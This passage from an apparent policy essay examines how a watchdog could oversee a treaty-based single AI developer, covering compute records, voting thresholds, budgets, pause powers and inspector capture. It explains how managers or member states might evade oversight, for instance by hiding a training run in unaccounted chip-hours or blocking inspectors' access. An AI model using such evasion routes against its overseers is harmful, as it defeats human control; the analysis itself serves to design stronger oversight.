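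A single AI developer would have no lawful competitors, so it would have little commercial reason to hide anything. But its security reasons would be stronger, because a government that wanted to break the ban would look for the details a thorough report contains. The watchdog could write a public report with its conclusions and a complete one for vetted officials from every member state to read on site. Those officials could then check whether a redaction protected a dangerous technique or just saved a manager from embarrassment, though people outside the member governments would still have to trust them.

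### What would be easier to watch

A single AI developer would also be easier to oversee in some ways. The CAO had to follow money through investment funds and six lenders to borrowers in remote villages. Inspectors of the developer could work permanently in one laboratory and a few data centers, and the treaty could secure the host countries' consent in advance.

Training an advanced model requires many chips, and the operator can keep useful records of how long each one runs and for whom. METR had access to such records at Anthropic. According to the passages in TheZvi, it was confident that growth in training compute (the amount of computing spent on training) had not sped up and so could not explain the faster progress, but it was much less certain about the other possible causes.

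The records would have to be more exact than ordinary accounts. A data center running 100,000 chips for a 30-day month uses 72 million chip-hours. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours, less than 4 percent of that. A small gap in the monthly total could therefore hide the training of a whole model, though not one of the most advanced. Managers could also label a forbidden experiment as a routine test, so inspectors would need to examine a random sample of jobs to check what the chips had actually run.

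The members' distrust of one another could help as well. If China and the United States both belonged, each would want to know whether the other had secretly copied a model or placed loyal staff in important jobs. Similar distrust led Brazil and Argentina, after years of worrying about each other's nuclear programs, to found a joint agency in 1991 in which each country's inspectors check the other's facilities. It has lasted more than three decades.

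But distrust gives members much more reason to look for cheating by others than for a danger they all accept, such as releasing a model early because every government wants to use it.

### Five members and one inquiry

Whether a suspicious member can keep an inquiry going depends on the voting rules. Suppose a single AI developer has five members, with 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 percent of the votes, and its watchdog opens an inquiry that the two largest members dislike.

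If a simple majority can halt an inquiry, the two largest members can do so on their own, because together they have 55 percent. If halting it takes 85 percent, any one of the three largest can prevent that alone, because the other four members have at most 80 percent. The member with 15 percent can't, because the others have exactly 85 percent, which is enough to halt the inquiry.

If appointing the watchdog's head required an 85 percent majority, each of the three largest members could veto every candidate and leave the post empty.

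| Decision | Votes required | Smallest group that can stop the watchdog |
|---|---|---|
| Halting an inquiry | More than 50 percent | The two largest members |
| Halting an inquiry | 85 percent | The three largest members and one other |
| Authorizing an inquiry | More than 50 percent | The largest member and either the second or third largest |
| Appointing the head | 85 percent | Any one of the three largest members |

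A high threshold therefore protects the watchdog only when the vote is about stopping it. If the watchdog needs permission to begin, it is easier to block, even when decisions take only a simple majority. The members with 30 and 20 percent of the vote could not halt an inquiry that started automatically, but they could block one that needed authorization, because the other three would have only 50 percent, which is not a majority.

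The CAO can decide to investigate without authorization, and IFC management can ask the board to review that decision only on specific technical grounds, according to LICADHO's *IFC Board to Review CAO's Decision to Investigate Cambodian MFI Complaint*.

Some arms-control rules let an inspection go ahead unless members block it, while others require members to approve it first. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a surprise inspection of another, and it goes ahead unless three quarters of the 41-member executive council vote against it within 12 hours. The treaty banning nuclear tests, which has not entered into force, would require 30 of 51 council members to approve an inspection. The chemical weapons rule makes inspections much harder to block, but in more than 25 years no government used it to demand one. Governments may fear retaliation, or prefer to settle suspicions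 quietly. A watchdog that can open inquiries itself doesn't have to wait for a government to request one.

The five members could each have one vote on appointing the watchdog's head, instead of voting by share. If any three votes were enough, no member would have a veto and the two largest could not choose an ally by themselves. An 85 percent threshold would then be useful for dismissing the head.

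### Conditions for a credible watchdog

The failures at the World Bank, the IMF and the UN suggest that a watchdog needs six things: a secured budget, an appointment that no member can veto, automatic access, a right to publish or at least to inform every member, a power to pause work, and review by someone other than the board. Each has a precedent, and the European Court of Auditors has more of them than most watchdogs do.

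European governments created the European Court of Auditors by treaty in 1975 to audit what is now the EU. Despite its name, it does not try cases or impose penalties. It has one member from each EU country. Governments nominate the members, and the Council, where those governments sit, appoints them for renewable six-year terms after consulting the European Parliament. Since 2003, the Council has not needed a unanimous vote to appoint them. Only the EU's Court of Justice can remove a member, and only if the auditors ask it to.

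**Budget.** At the UN, managers avoided audits by not paying for them, and the General Assembly let the Procurement Task Force's funding run out. A single AI developer's charter could give the watchdog a fixed share of the developer's spending. If the developer spent $50 billion a year, one percent would be $500 million, more than 90 times the Inspection Panel's budget.

A fixed funding formula protects a watchdog only partly. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau takes its money from the Federal Reserve, up to a legal limit, so Congress does not have to approve its funding every year. In February 2025 the bureau's new acting head, Russell Vought, declined to take the next payment, and that July Congress nearly halved the limit. The charter would have to make the payments automatic and the share hard to change.

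**Appointment.** A country that can veto appointments can stop a watchdog from working. World Trade Organization members appoint appeal judges by consensus. From 2017 the United States blocked new appointments because it objected to how the judges were ruling, and by December 2019 too few were left to hear an appeal. Candidates for the International Court of Justice, by contrast, need a majority in both the General Assembly and the Security Council, and the Council's permanent members have no veto. In 2017 Britain, a permanent member, withdrew its candidate, a sitting judge, after most of the Assembly had backed his Indian rival.

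EU institutions must give the Court of Auditors any document it needs for its work, but they have still disputed its access. The European Central Bank withheld some documents when the auditors examined how it supervised commercial banks, arguing that their mandate there was narrow. The auditors complained publicly in 2016, and the two sides did not sign an agreement on access until 2019.

At Anthropic, METR got most of what it asked for. But the company held back a few items it considered too sensitive, and the interviews excluded certain topics, according to passages in TheZvi. Inspectors of a single AI developer should have permanent accounts on its systems, so that to block them, managers would have to visibly cut off their access instead of quietly failing to answer a request.

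**Publication.** The Court of Auditors publishes its reports without needing permission from the institutions it audits. For every year from 2019 to 2024, it gave an adverse opinion on EU spending because it found too many errors. Publishing these opinions did not end the errors, but no government could claim that it had not known about them. Where publication would reveal a dangerous technique, a watchdog could instead follow the Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires the final report of a surprise inspection to go to every member, including the one inspected.

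**Pausing work.** None of the watchdogs at the World Bank, the IMF or the UN can stop a project, but national safety regulators can. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had slept on duty in the control room. The plant stayed closed for about two years. A nuclear regulator is a better guide for AI oversight than a development bank's complaint mechanism, because both a reactor and an AI model can still cause harm after inspectors have identified a fault.

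**Outside review.** The IFC's directors could judge their own case because nobody could review their decision. The European Central Bank, by contrast, was subject to the Court of Justice, which in 2003 annulled the bank's decision to keep the EU's anti-fraud office out of its internal affairs.

The UN has accepted something similar for its list of Al-Qaida suspects, whose assets governments must freeze. People on the list can ask an independent ombudsperson to review their case. Since 2011, a name the ombudsperson recommends removing comes off the list after 60 days unless all 15 members of the sanctions committee vote to keep it or one of them takes the matter to the Security Council. In the first ten years of this rule, the committee never voted to override a recommendation. So even the permanent members of the Security Council can accept a watchdog whose conclusions take effect by default.

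The circumstances were unusual, though. The EU's top court had ruled in 2008 that Europe could not freeze a person's assets without giving them a fair chance to challenge the listing, so the sanctions might have become unenforceable in Europe. No court would put such pressure on the founders of an immune AI developer. They would have to accept outside review while writing the treaty, before they knew which cases the developer would lose.

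### Would a strong watchdog leak secrets?

Every additional person who can see a model's design might sell it or be careless with it. Attackers already target evaluators. In March 2026, attackers stole a digital key from METR and used it to run up a large bill on public AI models. In May, others tried and failed to reach internal data through a part of METR's systems that it had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information in either incident but calls both near misses.

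Member states may also use inspectors as spies. In the 1990s American intelligence used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government, and newspaper reports of this in 1999 badly damaged the inspectors' reputation. The danger would be especially great at a single AI developer, because inspectors on loan from a government would be examining technology their government might want to copy.

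These are good reasons to control how inspectors work. They could be permanent employees instead of officials on loan, read sensitive files only on the developer's own machines, and work in pairs from different countries. But inspectors would add little to the risk of leaks from the developer's own staff. If 5,000 employees can see parts of the design, 100 inspectors would raise the number of people with access by 2 percent. The most damaging known leaks from the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, came from people who worked on it, such as the physicist Klaus Fuchs. Inspectors might also notice an employee copying files.

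### Would it cause deadlock?

A watchdog that can stop work might do so too often, or a member might use it to delay a project that helps its rivals. A time limit would reduce both dangers. The watchdog could pause a single training run for 14 days, and work would then resume unless an outside panel extended the pause. Four such pauses in a year would add up to 56 days, or about 15 percent of the year, even if the panel extended none of them.

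A company in a race might not be able to pause its work, but a monopoly could, unless its members suspected that someone was secretly building advanced AI elsewhere. The members would then resist every pause, so the watchdog's power would depend on how well governments enforced the ban.

Deadlock over appointments is easier to prevent. Members of the European Court of Auditors normally stay in office until they are replaced, so a government cannot empty the court by blocking new appointments. The World Trade Organization had no such rule for its appeal judges.

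### Who would keep the watchdog honest?

The developer or a powerful member could gain influence over the watchdog. The usual protections, such as fixed terms and rotation, slow this but do not prevent it. In 2021 the Court of Justice ruled that Karel Pinxten, who had spent 12 years at the Court of Auditors, had misused its expenses and his position, and it took away two thirds of his pension. His colleagues had brought the case, which suggests that a watchdog can deal with misconduct by its own members if it can take them to court.

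A less obvious kind of capture is more likely at a single AI developer. Inspectors who learn everything from the developer's researchers may come to share their assumptions about which risks matter, even if everyone acts honestly. The IMF's evaluators found that something similar had happened among the IMF's own economists before the financial crisis.

A second team could repeat a random tenth of the inspections without seeing the original results. If the two teams often disagreed, the members would know that at least one team was missing something. Agreement would be less informative if both teams had trained in the same laboratory, so some of the second team should come from related fields, such as computer security or nuclear safety, where people can gain experience without working for the monopoly.

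### What if the members collude?

A treaty cannot bind members who all agree to ignore it. They could rewrite the watchdog's mandate, as the IFC's board in effect did for microfinance, or tell the guards to keep the inspectors out. In the Oil-for-Food program, the Security Council's permanent members knew about Iraq's smuggling and let it continue.

Good rules can still increase the number of members who must agree to halt an inquiry. In the five-member example, two could halt one under simple majority voting, but it would take four under the 85 percent rule. Each additional government involved means more officials, opposition parties and journalists who might reveal the agreement.

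The charter could also make collusion slower and easier to see. Any vote to halt an inquiry, dismiss the watchdog's head or cut her budget could take effect only after 90 days, but each member's vote would be published immediately. In the meantime, she could tell the public whatever she was still free to disclose. Ruud Lubbers kept his post for months after investigators reported on him, but resigned within days of a newspaper publishing their evidence.

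This would not help against a secret agreement among all the members. They would control the buildings, the money and the laws that protect the inspectors, and they might need only a few weeks to do what they wanted with the models. Founders who fear such an agreement would have to limit what the organization may build.
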